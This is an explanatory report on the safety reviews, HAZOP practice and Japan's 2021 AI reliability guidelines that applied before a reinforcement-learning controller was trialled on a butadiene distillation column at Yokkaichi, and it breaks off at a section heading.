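# Safety Reviews Before AI Control Trials in Chemical Plants: What Operators and Vendors Have Disclosed

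## What a safety review before start-up covers, and where a learned controller fits in a plant

Chemical plants run largely on automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels, control programs compare the readings with targets, and valves open or close in response. Engineers have usually written or tuned those programs. Since 2020, a few chemical and energy companies have let a learned controller adjust valves or targets in a working plant. A learned controller is a control program whose rule for acting comes from machine learning. An error by the controller can release flammable or toxic material, so companies examine such a change before it goes live. Any structured examination of this kind is called a hazard review.

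The best documented case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials, then the elastomers business of the chemical company JSR, ran the column when the project began in August 2020. Its partner was Yokogawa, a maker of plant control systems, which had developed the algorithm Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In this case it trained on a plant simulator. The resulting controller took over two valves in January 2022 and ran them for 35 days. Ten months earlier, a government body had published a summary of an AI reliability assessment for the column.

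To judge what companies have disclosed about such trials, readers need to know what protects a plant and what engineers normally write down before they change it.

### The column and its two valves

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. Heat at the bottom boils the mixture, and the vapour rises. Substances with lower boiling points leave at the top, and the rest collects as liquid below. Butadiene arrives mixed with substances that boil at nearly the same temperature, which leaves little room for error. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account of the project that includes interviews with plant staff, the liquid level and the supply of waste heat and steam need tight control. A fluctuating level harms the product, and using steam where waste heat would be enough costs money.

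Rain or snow makes this harder because it can change the air temperature abruptly, according to a joint press release with JSR (Yokogawa, 2022). Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. Each time, they had to allow for the effect on the level.

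Conventional automation comes in two kinds. PID control, the workhorse, looks at a single measurement and computes a correction from its error $e$, the gap between target and reading:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The output $u$ might be a valve opening. The first term depends on the present error, the second on the error accumulated so far and the third on how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants. Advanced process control (APC) sits above several such loops. It uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and sends new targets to the PID loops. According to Yokogawa, PID copes badly with several disturbances at once, while APC struggles with rapid vaporisation or large changes in the material's composition.

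Staff at Yokkaichi said they had tried and failed to automate the two valves with conventional control and APC. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the plant's owner and a vendor selling an alternative, and none of the accounts describes the schemes the engineers tried or how they fell short.

### From the control loop to the relief valve

Engineers arrange control and protection in layers, so that if one fails, another is still in place. *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls for evidence that a site has allocated its safety functions to appropriate layers. COMAH is the British regime for major-hazard sites.

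The PID loops and any APC above them form the innermost layer, which keeps the process near its targets. They run in or through the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's ordinary computer control system. Operators also use the DCS screens to watch the process and enter settings by hand. At Yokkaichi the DCS is Yokogawa's CENTUM VP.

Alarms come next. An alarm only alerts an operator that a reading has left its normal range, and the operator must then act in time. HSE's *Control systems*, a guidance page for assessing major-hazard sites, puts the usual chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at 1 in 10, or 1 in 100 where design and training are exceptionally good. A plant may therefore claim only modest credit for an alarm. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a low-integrity alarm function with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10,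 and treats any function claimed to achieve more as a safety instrumented system.

The next layer after the operator is automatic protection. An interlock is logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a limit is passed, whoever or whatever gave the command. A safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state using its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control. The separation matters because some interlocks run inside the DCS and can fail along with it. The last layer is relief devices, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens without a computer when the pressure gets too high.

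A learned controller that sets a valve belongs in the innermost layer. APC typically sends a target to a PID loop, which then moves the valve. The Yokkaichi controller instead sets the manipulated variable, the valve opening, which an operator used to type into the DCS. Its mistakes reach the valve directly unless a limit or interlock stops them.

That position matters in a safety assessment because HSE treats failure of the control system as part of what starts an accident and gives the system no credit for reducing risk. Nor may an assessor assume that the system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or roughly eleven years of continuous running. A controller therefore cannot replace an alarm or a trip, however well it performs. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa user conference in 2026 that the AI model "was never the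 only safety barrier", according to Control Global, but under HSE's approach the model would not count as a barrier at all.

Handing over the valves to a learned controller also changes the operator's job. An operator who resets two valves every 15 minutes looks at the level each time, and may notice a sticking valve or a drifting sensor long before an alarm sounds. If the operator only monitors, there is less reason to look. A hazard review of the controller should therefore cover the loss of this regular check as well as the new program.

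### What a review leaves on paper

The standard method in the process industries is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a team of about five to eight people, including designers, an instrument engineer and operating staff, led by a chairperson who has experience of the method and no stake in the plant. The team examines one pipe or vessel at a time. The process designer explains its purpose, and the team then applies guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse" to flow, level, pressure or temperature. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what safeguards already exist. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they record an action and who is responsible for it, and can leave solving the problem until after the meeting.

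The review produces a set of worksheets. The guidelines give the example of a fictitious refinery with a distillation column, where the row for high level lists a level controller fault as the cause. Liquid floods the line from the reboiler, the heat exchanger that boils the column's contents, and the reboiler stops working. The team finds no existing safeguard and recommends a high-level alarm independent of the level controller. It also recommends an alarm for low level, but says this one need not be independent because low level has no dangerous consequences.

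The same guidelines recommend considering a separate computer HAZOP where the control system is complex enough, because electronic systems fail in different ways from pipes and pumps. For example, one faulty input/output card can disable several control and information channels at once. The guidelines also list poorly considered software changes as a source of danger. Under the guidelines, a plant's HAZOP is incomplete until someone has reviewed its electronic systems with a computer HAZOP or an equivalent technique.

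The law determines when a plant must do any of this. The United States has an unusually explicit rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, set out in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. Among other things, it covers processes with 10,000 pounds or more of highly flammable gas, such as butadiene. The employer must carry out a process hazard analysis, update it at least every five years and keep it for the life of the process. HAZOP is one permitted method. The analysis must address human factors and the consequences of failed controls.

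Between those updates, management of change takes over. This is the procedure by which a plant reviews and approves a modification before using it. Under paragraph (l) of the American rule, written procedures must address the following before any change other than a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the existing design specification:

- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
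- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- who has to authorise it

Affected workers must also receive information and training before start-up. A non-binding appendix includes "computer program revisions" and experimental equipment in its list of changes. It warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and advises employers to set a time limit on them and make sure the plant returns to its original condition. A 35-day trial of a learned controller in the United States would very likely count as a change.

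For a minor, well-understood change, the appendix accepts a checklist reviewed by an authorised person. For a complex change, it says that a hazard evaluation, with approval from operations, maintenance and safety departments, "may be appropriate". The depth of the review therefore depends heavily on who decides whether a new control program is complex.

The pre-startup safety review is the final check that the equipment matches its specification, that safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate, that the change has gone through management of change, and that workers have been trained. For a modified plant, the eCFR text requires this review only if the modification is significant enough to change the process safety information, which includes safe operating limits, piping and instrument diagrams, and interlocks. A controller that moves the same valves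 between the same limits might leave much of that information unchanged, so an employer could argue that no review was due. New control connections on the instrument diagram would weaken that argument.

In its guidance, Britain's HSE says that use of a "learning system for direct process control should be considered novel" and that its risks should be adequately assessed. The page is undated and cites a 1996 internal memo on this point, so the sentence was not written with reinforcement learning in mind, but it fits the Yokkaichi controller closely.

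In Japan, the High Pressure Gas Safety Act applies to plants that handle pressurised gases. Under Article 1, in the English version published by Japanese Law Translation, the Act's purpose is to prevent disasters by regulating the production, storage and handling of such gases and by encouraging companies' voluntary safety activities. Article 1 does not establish whether a new control program on existing valves needs official approval, and the American provisions do not answer that question for Japan.

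### "More level", with the learned controller as the cause

The row below is an invented example and does not come from the Yokkaichi trial. It follows the layout of the New South Wales worksheet and assumes that one of the two valves lets liquid out of the bottom of the column. The safeguards are typical.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More level | Cold feed and a sudden rainstorm coincide, a state absent from training. The learned controller closes the outlet valve too far and keeps it there. | Liquid floods the line from the reboiler. Boiling falters and off-grade product leaves the column. If the level keeps rising, liquid may enter the vapour line and pressure may build. | Fixed limits on valve opening; high-level alarm; operator stops the AI and returns to conventional control; automatic trip that shuts off the feed; relief valve.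 | Instrument engineer: confirm that alarm and trip use level sensors that the controller does not read. Process engineer: run this state on the simulator and record the valve movements. Complete both before the AI gets direct control. |

HSE's figures allow a rough estimate of how often flooding would occur despite the alarm and the trip. One dangerous control failure per 100,000 hours is about 0.088 a year. If every such failure raises the level, the operator misses one alarm in ten and the trip fails one time in ten, flooding would occur about once in 1,100 years. But if the controller, alarm and trip share one level sensor and it sticks at a normal reading, neither safeguard responds and the frequency rises towards once in eleven years. This is the reason for the first action in the row.

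The starting failure rate is the weak point in this calculation. HSE wants a control system's failure rate to be based on operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data. Yokogawa announced the Yokkaichi controller as a world first, based on its own survey, and a first of its kind has no such operating experience. If the controller made dangerous errors ten times as often as assumed, the 1,100 years would fall to about 110.

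The team also can't easily fill in the "cause" column for a learned controller. They can work out which way a PID loop will move a valve by putting the error into its formula, and they can follow an interlock's logic diagram from sensor to shut-off. A learned controller has a rule too, but it is spread over numerical parameters set by training rather than chosen one by one, and the practical way to find out what the controller does in a given state is to run it in that state. Even ten measurements with only five possible values each give nearly ten million combinations, without counting the different orders in which those combinations could occur.

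Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP but does not say in the release what the explanation consists of. It also defines this class of AI as robust enough to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", and a HAZOP team would want to know what that extent is. The American appendix advises that operating instructions describe the logic of control software, because it may not otherwise be apparent to the operator. It is unclear what such a description would contain for a learned controller. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa, as praise, that the program sometimes makes valve movements "that humans would never think of" and that they could learn from watching. A HAZOP depends on people thinking of causes, so a team may miss those that involve such movements.

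The team can check the plant's safety without predicting the controller, by assuming that it may command any valve opening at any moment and checking that the plant survives. Teams already do something similar in ordinary HAZOPs when they ask what happens if a valve sticks open or shut. The check is harder when two valves move together, because each setting can look reasonable while the pair slowly drives the level the wrong way, but independent alarms and trips should still catch the result.

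I find the reply convincing on consequences.

HSE asks that control failures not trigger the protective system more often than its designers anticipated. A trip that fails one time in ten is adequate only if the controller's failures rarely require it to act. How often a learned controller will fail this way depends on how well it was trained and tested, and a HAZOP worksheet has no column for that. Japan's ministries began to address this gap in November 2020 with the Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety.

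## Japan's method for assessing AI in plants, 2020 to 2021

*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) gives companies a procedure for deciding how strongly a machine-learning component must avoid harmful errors, and what its developers must therefore do about data, testing and upkeep. Three Japanese government bodies issued the Guidelines jointly: the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA). They work together through the standing council to prevent accidents at refineries and chemical sites. The first edition appeared in November 2020 and the second, cited here, in March 2021.

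Plants were ageing and short of safety staff, and pilot projects had suggested that AI could help, but owners hesitated to go further. In interviews for the Guidelines, one plant owner said that the company could not leave important equipment to AI because nobody had assessed its reliability well enough. It would hand over only non-critical equipment, which might not need inspecting anyway. Another owner feared huge losses if an AI fault stopped the plant, and a vendor had trouble convincing customers that its AI was reliable. These few anonymous remarks do not measure industry opinion, but they explain why the ministries wanted a common method. FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a short summary of the second edition, gives the aim as promoting AI in plants where safety is vital. The ministries therefore wanted to help companies adopt AI as well as to make them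 careful.

### Advice, with one link to binding rules

The FDMA sent the first edition to prefectures and fire departments in November 2020 with a covering notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドライン等の送付について* (2020). It sent the second in March 2021 with another, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021). The agency describes both notices as advice under Article 37 of the Fire Organization Act.

The FAQ that the Liaison Council added in 2021 mentions one link to binding rules. A notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, revised in 2020, makes clear that companies may use AI in completion, safety and daily inspections, and obliges them to consider safety by referring to material such as the Guidelines. A controller that moves valves does not carry out an inspection, so the FAQ does not show that the companies at Yokkaichi had to use the Guidelines. The procedure also has no step at which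 a regulator approves the result. Staff of the plant owner and its suppliers do all the work, and the owner explains it to the authorities if necessary.

The council also limited the Guidelines to one risk, a wrong output from the machine-learning component. They do not cover hardware failures, faults in other software, operators' procedures or cyberattacks. A plant that introduces AI must still carry out management of change, but the Guidelines contain no method for it. Each assessment covers one component at one plant, so even a controller that has worked well needs a new assessment when it moves to another plant.

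### From the users' needs to the training data

The procedure comes from a general guideline on machine-learning quality that Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) published in 2020. The council kept AIST's structure but dropped its fairness criterion, because AI in a plant acts on equipment rather than citizens.

A company first defines the quality in use, which is what users need from the whole system. In the council's example, a system that examines photographs of pipes should miss none that need a visual inspection. The company then derives the external quality, which is what the machine-learning component must do to meet that need. In this example, the component must very rarely judge that a pipe needs no inspection when it does. The company can wait to set numerical targets until the developers have seen their data and the results of a pilot.

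The company grades external quality separately for risk avoidance and performance. Risk avoidance concerns errors that could injure people or damage property, such as passing a corroded pipe, and its level can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. Performance concerns productivity, where a good long-run average matters more than any single output. Sending an inspector to a sound pipe is a performance failure. The performance level is 0 if there is no target yet, 1 if the developers promise their best effort, and 2 if the target is mandatory or especially demanding.

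These grades then fix the level of internal quality, which covers how developers build, test and maintain the component:

| Risk avoidance level | Performance level | Internal quality level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | none | 3 |

The stricter of the risk avoidance and performance levels determines the required internal quality level. A controller with a risk avoidance level of 0 and a performance level of 2 must meet internal quality level 2, even though the owner's concern is efficiency, not danger. The level applies to each of the eight axes of internal quality except uniformity of datasets, which has separate requirements for risk avoidance and performance.

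| Axis | What the developers must do |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency of requirement analysis | Establish which situations the component will meet in use and which it will not handle |
| Coverage for distinguished problem cases | Turn those situations into a manageable list of cases, including risky combinations |
| Coverage of datasets | Collect enough data for every case |
| Uniformity of datasets | Represent each case as often as it occurs in reality |
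| Correctness of the trained model | Show that the component responds properly to the prepared data |
| Stability of the trained model | Show that it responds similarly to new inputs that resemble the prepared data |
| Reliability of underlying software systems | Use dependable software and check that it behaves the same in development and in the plant |
| Maintainability of qualities in use | Keep up the initial quality as the plant ages and changes |

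Coverage and uniformity conflict. A rainstorm that coincides with unusually cold feed is rare, so data in realistic proportions contain few examples of it, but a controller needs examples of it to be safe. The council lets developers decide how to balance the two.

At level 1, developers examine and record the main causes of deteriorating quality, such as weather or a change of product. At level 2, they analyse the risks more systematically and, for the most important factors, cover every combination of values from two factors. The earlier example of ten measurements with five possible values each has only 1,125 such pairs, and each case contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen cases can include them all. Those cases would still miss most combinations of three values. Covering pairs also doesn't account for the order of events, which matters for a controller because each valve movement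 changes the next reading. At level 3, developers set a stricter standard where the risk calls for it, for instance covering combinations of three values.

Developers satisfy a level by meeting each requirement or explaining why it does not apply. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that its AI meets level 2 unless the company also publishes those explanations.

### Setting the risk avoidance level

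The company first decides whether it needs to assess the safety integrity level (SIL) of the plant's safety-related systems. A SIL grades how reliably a safety function works when needed. The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 define four levels, from 1 (lowest) to 4. At SIL 1, a safety function that is rarely needed may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed.

If these functional safety standards apply to the equipment, the Liaison Council expects a SIL assessment. The company can skip a new one if an accepted method such as HAZOP has already confirmed the plant's safety. It can also do so if independent systems of verified reliability keep the plant safe whatever the AI does. In those cases, or if the standards do not apply, it reads the level from a table:

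| Worst harm from an error | The AI's decision is final | A person confirms each decision | The AI only informs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: death, disabling injury or many serious injuries, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| II: other injuries that need medical attention, or ¥10 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
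| III: scratches, or less than ¥10 million | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| III′: as III, but those at risk could easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| IV: no injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst type of harm determines the row. Direct damage includes the cost of repairs, cleaning and emergency response. Lost production counts only if the company chooses to include it, though the council considers including it unavoidable when the AI is meant to prevent such losses.

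The columns show how far a human can avoid the consequences of an error. Closed-loop operation falls in the left column because the AI's output goes to the plant without approval. On a plain reading, an operator override does not move it to the middle column, which requires a person to check every decision before it takes effect. A closed-loop controller can therefore get a level from the table only if its errors would do almost no harm, or minor harm that people could easily avoid.

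The table does not include how often errors happen. The council treats every error as highly likely, so the company does not have to estimate a failure rate for a new kind of controller. The earlier estimate of how often a column would flood depended on that rate.

One of two ways conventional protection can lower the level is through an external safety mechanism that monitors the AI's output and can limit or overwrite it, for example by capping a valve opening. If the mechanism runs constantly and its designers worked from a SIL assessment, the company may lower the level by one step, such as from 0.2 to 0.1. But the company cannot use the mechanism to move out of a cell that calls for a SIL assessment.

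Independent safety systems, such as interlocks, protect the plant regardless of what the AI reads, calculates or commands. They reduce the severity of an error, which can move the case to a lower row. If they rule out both injury and direct damage, the level falls to 0. The company may count them only if it can justify their reliability under the functional safety standards. The council also lists alarm systems as an example of such systems, although HSE gives alarms only modest credit.

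Where a SIL assessment is necessary, the company determines whether the machine-learning component performs any part of the safety function. The council forbids assigning the component SIL 2 or higher, citing the state of international discussion in March 2021, and a company whose assessment gives that result must redesign the system. A component assigned SIL 1 gets risk avoidance level 1. If the component has no SIL, the company returns to the table and reads any cell marked for a SIL assessment as level 0.2. Level 1 does not qualify a component for use as a SIL 1 safety function, because that use requires conformity with IEC 61508.

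This scheme fits a detector better than a controller. The council suggests safety integrity level (SIL) failure rates as a possible reference for numerical targets, and its example is the probability that a function fails when it is needed. That measure suits a detector, which can miss a leak. A controller can create the danger itself, for example by flooding a column, so the important measure is how many times a year it does so.

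### The levels for an invented steam valve

Suppose a learned controller sets the steam valve on the reboiler of a small solvent column. If it opens the valve too far, the pressure rises and hot solvent may escape, injuring someone badly enough to need treatment and causing ¥20 million of damage. This would be a severity II accident. Because the functional safety standards do not otherwise apply to this equipment, the owner can start with the table.

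In advisory operation, the operator reads the proposed opening and decides whether to use it. The right-hand column gives a safety level of 0.2 for this case. A properly designed cap on the proposed opening that is always active lowers the safety level to 0.1, which requires internal quality level 1. If the contract also fixes a minimum saving of steam, the performance level is 2 and the developers must meet internal quality level 2 instead.

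The owner then closes the loop. The severity is the same, but the left-hand column requires a SIL assessment and the cap no longer helps. The owner installs a trip that shuts off the steam at high pressure, with its own sensor and valve, and verifies it under the functional safety standards. With the trip working, nobody gets hurt, but each emergency shutdown costs ¥3 million in cleaning and repairs. This is severity III, which still requires a SIL assessment. If the assessment assigns the controller no SIL, the controller's level is 0.2. If the owner considers ¥3 million insignificant, the severity is IV and the level is 0.

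For a closed-loop controller, much therefore depends on what counts as insignificant damage, but the council gives no figure. For comparison, it reproduces an industry accident scale with one class for damage of ¥2.5 million to ¥10 million and another for anything less. The scale suggests a boundary, but the council does not adopt it.

The trip can still fail, so the controller's error rate still matters. At level 0, however, the council asks only for standard quality control for risk avoidance. Developers of a better-protected controller therefore have to show less about how often the plant will need that protection.

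The council justifies this arrangement by arguing that machine learning cannot in principle be right every time, because its data are only samples of reality. It concludes that a plant should rely for safety on the conventional systems and people around the AI. This limits the consequences of an error, but HSE also sets a condition on how often control failures may trigger the protective system. To meet it, the owner would also need a limit on the controller's error rate, which level 0 does not provide.

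### What the council asks of an AI that sets operating conditions

The Guidelines cover five typical uses of AI in plants. The one most like the use at Yokkaichi is "optimization of operation", in which an AI trained by reinforcement learning proposes operating values to raise output, reduce losses or save energy. As an example, the council cites Yokogawa's project at a butadiene plant. It says the AI there serves as a reference and people decide whether to use its values.

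The use case assumes advisory operation, which puts it in the right-hand column of the table. It also assumes that an external safety mechanism checks the proposed values against the state of the equipment, and that the plant's existing alarms and emergency shutdown are in place. Under these assumptions, the AI has no SIL and its risk avoidance level is between 0 and 0.2. The council warns that the results may differ for similar systems.

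For safety, the quality in use is that the AI must not cause operating conditions beyond what the equipment can safely bear. The matching external quality is that its values stay within the corresponding range. For performance, the council's examples are a certain percentage increase in production during steady operation and a shorter transition after events such as a start-up.

The council accepts training on a simulator because a real plant produces too little data on some conditions, such as operation near the equipment's upper limits. But developers must fully verify the simulator and check whether their data include disturbances such as weather. The use case sets no tolerance for the difference between simulator and plant, so the owner and vendor have to decide what counts as full verification.

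They must also test the AI before it is put into use. The council notes that developers of reinforcement learning often expect to deploy a system untested and let it improve in operation, but it rules this out for plants. It advises restricting the range of the AI's output, since pushing operating conditions to the limit to meet a target can make the process unstable. Once the AI is in use, staff should keep monitoring its recommendations and update the model whenever the equipment or operating procedures change.

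None of this describes an AI that moves a valve itself. The council's slide presentation on the Guidelines, *プラント保安分野ＡＩ信頼性評価ガイドライン及び活用事例集について*, shows a future in which AI makes decisions and acts on them, but a footnote adds that AI will mainly support people for the time being. If people check the output today but the company may automate that step later, the council advises in the FAQ that the company consider in advance how the risk avoidance level might rise and note this in the assessment record.

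### What remains for HAZOP

The FDMA's summary of the March 2021 revision begins with how the AI assessment relates to established methods such as HAZOP and FMEA. In FMEA, or failure modes and effects analysis, analysts examine how each component could fail and what would follow. The council put the explanation of this relationship in the chapter on setting levels, not in the FAQ.

The conventional review supplies facts that the AI assessment needs. It can excuse the company from a new SIL assessment, and the council gives three examples:

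- a HAZOP that found no dangerous scenarios at all
- a HAZOP in which the machine-learning system neither starts a dangerous scenario nor helps it spread
- a plant with a sufficiently reliable automatic shutdown

The review also helps set the severity in the table, but the company may use the results this way only if it can adequately justify them.

The conventional review therefore still has to establish what happens if a valve goes to the wrong position, which safeguards would respond and how reliable they are. The AI assessment starts from those answers and examines whether developers have taken due care, including whether their data cover the risky situations, how they tested the model and who will notice if it deteriorates. According to the FAQ, a company can demonstrate an AI's reliability if other systems and people suitably limit what it has to do, if the processes for training, testing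 and operating it are sound, and if it has been tested enough. The conventional review provides most of the evidence for those limits.

The AI assessment gives a HAZOP team states to run on the simulator, taken from the developers' list of problem cases. It does not explain why a learned controller might choose a particular valve opening.

A HAZOP done before the AI project began is a weak basis for skipping the SIL assessment, because the council does not expressly require that the HAZOP team considered the AI as a possible cause. The team may have found no dangerous scenario because an experienced operator was adjusting the valves by hand. The severity table offers some protection, since the company must still consult it and state what harm an AI error could do.

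### The committee and its members' own projects

A working group met from April 2020 to March 2021 to prepare the Guidelines, with the Mitsubishi Research Institute as its secretariat. Yoshiyuki Yamashita, a professor of chemical engineering at Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, chaired the group. It had 20 members, including the chair, and 13 of them worked for companies. The 13 included Keiichiro Kobuchi, a senior manager in Yokogawa's AI business, and Masataka Masutani, general manager of production technology at JSR. Both later took part in the trial project at Yokkaichi.

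The council's *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021) summarises seven example assessments that accompanied the second edition, including the one for Yokkaichi. Nine companies contributed to the assessments, and all except Seibu Oil had someone in the working group if JGC's group companies count as one.

Yokogawa and JSR assessed their own project using criteria that their own managers had helped to write, so the result is not an independent check. The overlap does not show that Kobuchi or Masutani shaped the method to suit their column, and the membership list does not record who drafted what. A method for plants also needs people who know how plants run, and other members came from AIST, the High Pressure Gas Safety Institute of Japan and national research institutes for fire and occupational safety. Yokkaichi City and Mie Prefecture, where the plant is, sent observers to the working group, but from departments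 for commerce and industry, not fire safety.

The Guidelines do little to bring in an outsider later. In the model division of work, the staff responsible for plant systems, who may work for the owner or a system vendor, set the risk avoidance level, and a manager from the field reviews it. The environment and safety department reviews the surrounding protection and the test results, but not the level. The council says that quality assurance may need a suitable degree of independence from the development team, and refers companies to the standards they already follow. The FAQ does state, however, that a vendor cannot judge the impact of AI errors without the plant owner.

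The council promised to keep revising the Guidelines as the technology and the functional safety standards develop, but no edition after March 2021 has been found. *原子力分野の AI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発*, by Kawai, Onodera and colleagues, several of whom work at the Mitsubishi Research Institute, uses the Guidelines as the basis for a draft approach to AI in nuclear plants and adapts the simple method for grading risk avoidance. For chemical plants, the ban on SIL 2 still appears to reflect the international discussion of early 2021.

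## The assessments published in March 2021

The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020. According to Yokogawa, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) selected it for a 2020 subsidy programme to modernise industrial safety. The programme aimed to make sites safer with fewer people and supported 31 projects, including explosion-proof drones and remote monitoring of power stations.

The programme's casebook, *スマート保安事例集*, presents ten of these projects. It aims to persuade managers who doubted the benefits of such technology, so its single page on Yokkaichi is partly promotional, but it also gives the order in which the companies planned to proceed. The algorithm learned by trial and error on a plant simulator because experimenting on the real plant was difficult. The companies then evaluated the safety of the resulting control model "from various angles" before trying it in the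 plant in advisory operation. Their final aim was automatic control.

The companies say that safety was reviewed "from various angles" before the AI was first used in the plant. The casebook does not give the method, the reviewers or the findings. A HAZOP, a batch of simulator runs or an assessment under the Guidelines would all fit the description.

The companies expected to save about 70 person-days a year once the AI moved the valves. If a person-day is eight hours and operators adjust the valves every 15 minutes all year, the saving is just under a minute per adjustment. Most of it depends on closed-loop operation, since in advisory operation an operator still has to review and act on each proposal. That minute is also when the operator regularly looks at the column, so the saving would remove that check too.

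The companies also built a system that shows the state of the process and another that measures the AI's effect. They envisioned later adding a separate AI to judge both in real time. That AI might notice a controller going wrong, but it would also be a machine-learning component and would need its own assessment.

### A trial of the Guidelines as well as of the AI

The Guidelines were still a draft when the Yokkaichi project started. The working group held its fifth meeting on 26 August 2020, according to METI's *令和２年度新エネルギー等の保安規制高度化事業（プラントIT化促進に向けた調査）報告書* (2021), written by the Mitsubishi Research Institute. The institute writes that it supported three of the seven example assessments: two by Yokogawa, on pipe thickness and catalysts, and one by Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC, on photographs of pipes. It met the companies regularly, helped them apply the Guidelines, and used their feedback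 to improve the second edition.

Companies tried out the remaining types of use under a separate support contract, managed by the body that administered the subsidy. By elimination, this contract covered Yokkaichi. The subsidy programme therefore paid towards both the AI and the help with assessing it. METI's report does not describe the work under that contract, but in the institute's own three trials the companies were testing the procedure and its forms as well as their AI. An assessment made for this purpose can still be thorough, but it is not evidence that anyone used the result to decide whether the AI could start.

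### Two AIs that set operating conditions

The results appeared in the Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), which has about five slides on each project. In two of the seven projects, an AI sets plant operating conditions. Case 5-2 is Yokogawa and JSR's Yokkaichi project. Case 5-1 comes from ENEOS Corporation, an oil refiner, and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer. ENEOS Corporation is a different company from ENEOS Materials, which later took over the Yokkaichi column.

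| | Yokkaichi (5-2) | ENEOS Corporation (5-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Reinforcement learning | Supervised regression |
| Training data | Data from a process simulator | Time series of fluid properties, flow, temperature, pressure and liquid level |
| Test data | The past year's data from the real equipment | The same kinds of process data |
| Use of the output | An operator judges every proposal | The output goes directly into plant operation |
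| Risk avoidance | Output stays within the range matching the equipment's allowable safety specifications; proposed values reach a certain accuracy | Output stays within the range of allowable safe operation; the AI indicates whether the plant is inside or outside its trained range |
| Performance | Indicators of energy efficiency stay above a certain level | Alarms caused by disturbances fall as close to zero as possible; the combined money value of production and energy efficiency stays above a certain level |

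The AI at Yokkaichi was meant to maintain product quality through finer adjustments and to save energy. It reads data from the column, such as the temperature and the amounts of feed and product, and calculates the operating values that save the most energy within the safe range. It presents these values to the operator, who judges from experience whether they are appropriate and decides how to run the plant.

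The assessment describes an AI that advises operators, but the requirements and benefits the companies list mostly apply to an AI that operates the plant itself. The functional requirements include to "use AI control" to do the equivalent of manual operation, and to operate automatically in finer detail than an operator does. The companies also expect to have fewer staff on duty around the clock.

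### What the Yokkaichi requirements would catch

The range limit is the most concrete safeguard in the case. Yokogawa and JSR limit the values the AI may propose so that it does not cause operating conditions beyond what the equipment can safely bear. The limit blocks absurd values, but it does not by itself keep the plant within safe operating conditions. Suppose an outlet valve may be set anywhere from 20% to 80% open, and at 25% liquid leaves the column more slowly than it enters. A controller that holds the valve at 25% stays within the limit while the liquid level rises.

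The summary does not give the range or show whether the limit is part of the machine-learning component or separate logic that checks the component's output. The limit's location affects the assessment because the council allows a lower risk avoidance level only for a mechanism outside the component.

The accuracy requirement is harder to interpret because the summary does not identify the standard for measuring accuracy. The companies want output that is stable under various conditions, and they express this as a certain "prediction accuracy" for the operating values. Unlike a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, which can be checked the next day, a proposed valve opening has no correct answer unless someone chooses a standard to compare it with. If the standard is operators' past settings, a controller that found a better way to run the column would score badly. If it is the best setting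 according to the simulator, the score depends on how faithful the simulator is.

An accurate controller can also be unstable. Its output could be within one percentage point of the chosen standard nearly all the time and still jump by 20 points when the temperature crosses a certain value. The Guidelines treat correctness and stability as separate axes of internal quality, so the companies may have addressed stability separately.

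Testing on the past year's data was sensible because it exposed a model trained entirely on simulated readings to real ones, with their noise and a full cycle of seasons. But recorded data cannot show how the column would have responded to the AI. Suppose that at 10:00 the operator set a valve to 40%, and the AI, given the same readings, proposes 46%. The 10:15 reading reflects the 40% setting, so the record does not show what 46% would have done. The test can therefore reveal strange proposals, but not the effect of a series of proposals, because each one would change the next reading. To see that effect, the companies needed the simulator or the plant itself. They could also have used the year's data to check the simulator, but the summary does not mention such a check.

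The operator's judgement covers some of these gaps as long as the AI only advises. An operator who has run the column for years would probably reject a valve opening that let the level climb. This protection is weaker where the AI is supposed to do better than people, because the operator has only experience to judge whether an unfamiliar proposal is an improvement or a mistake. Finer adjustments may also mean more proposals to judge per hour and less time for each.

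### The signal for unfamiliar conditions

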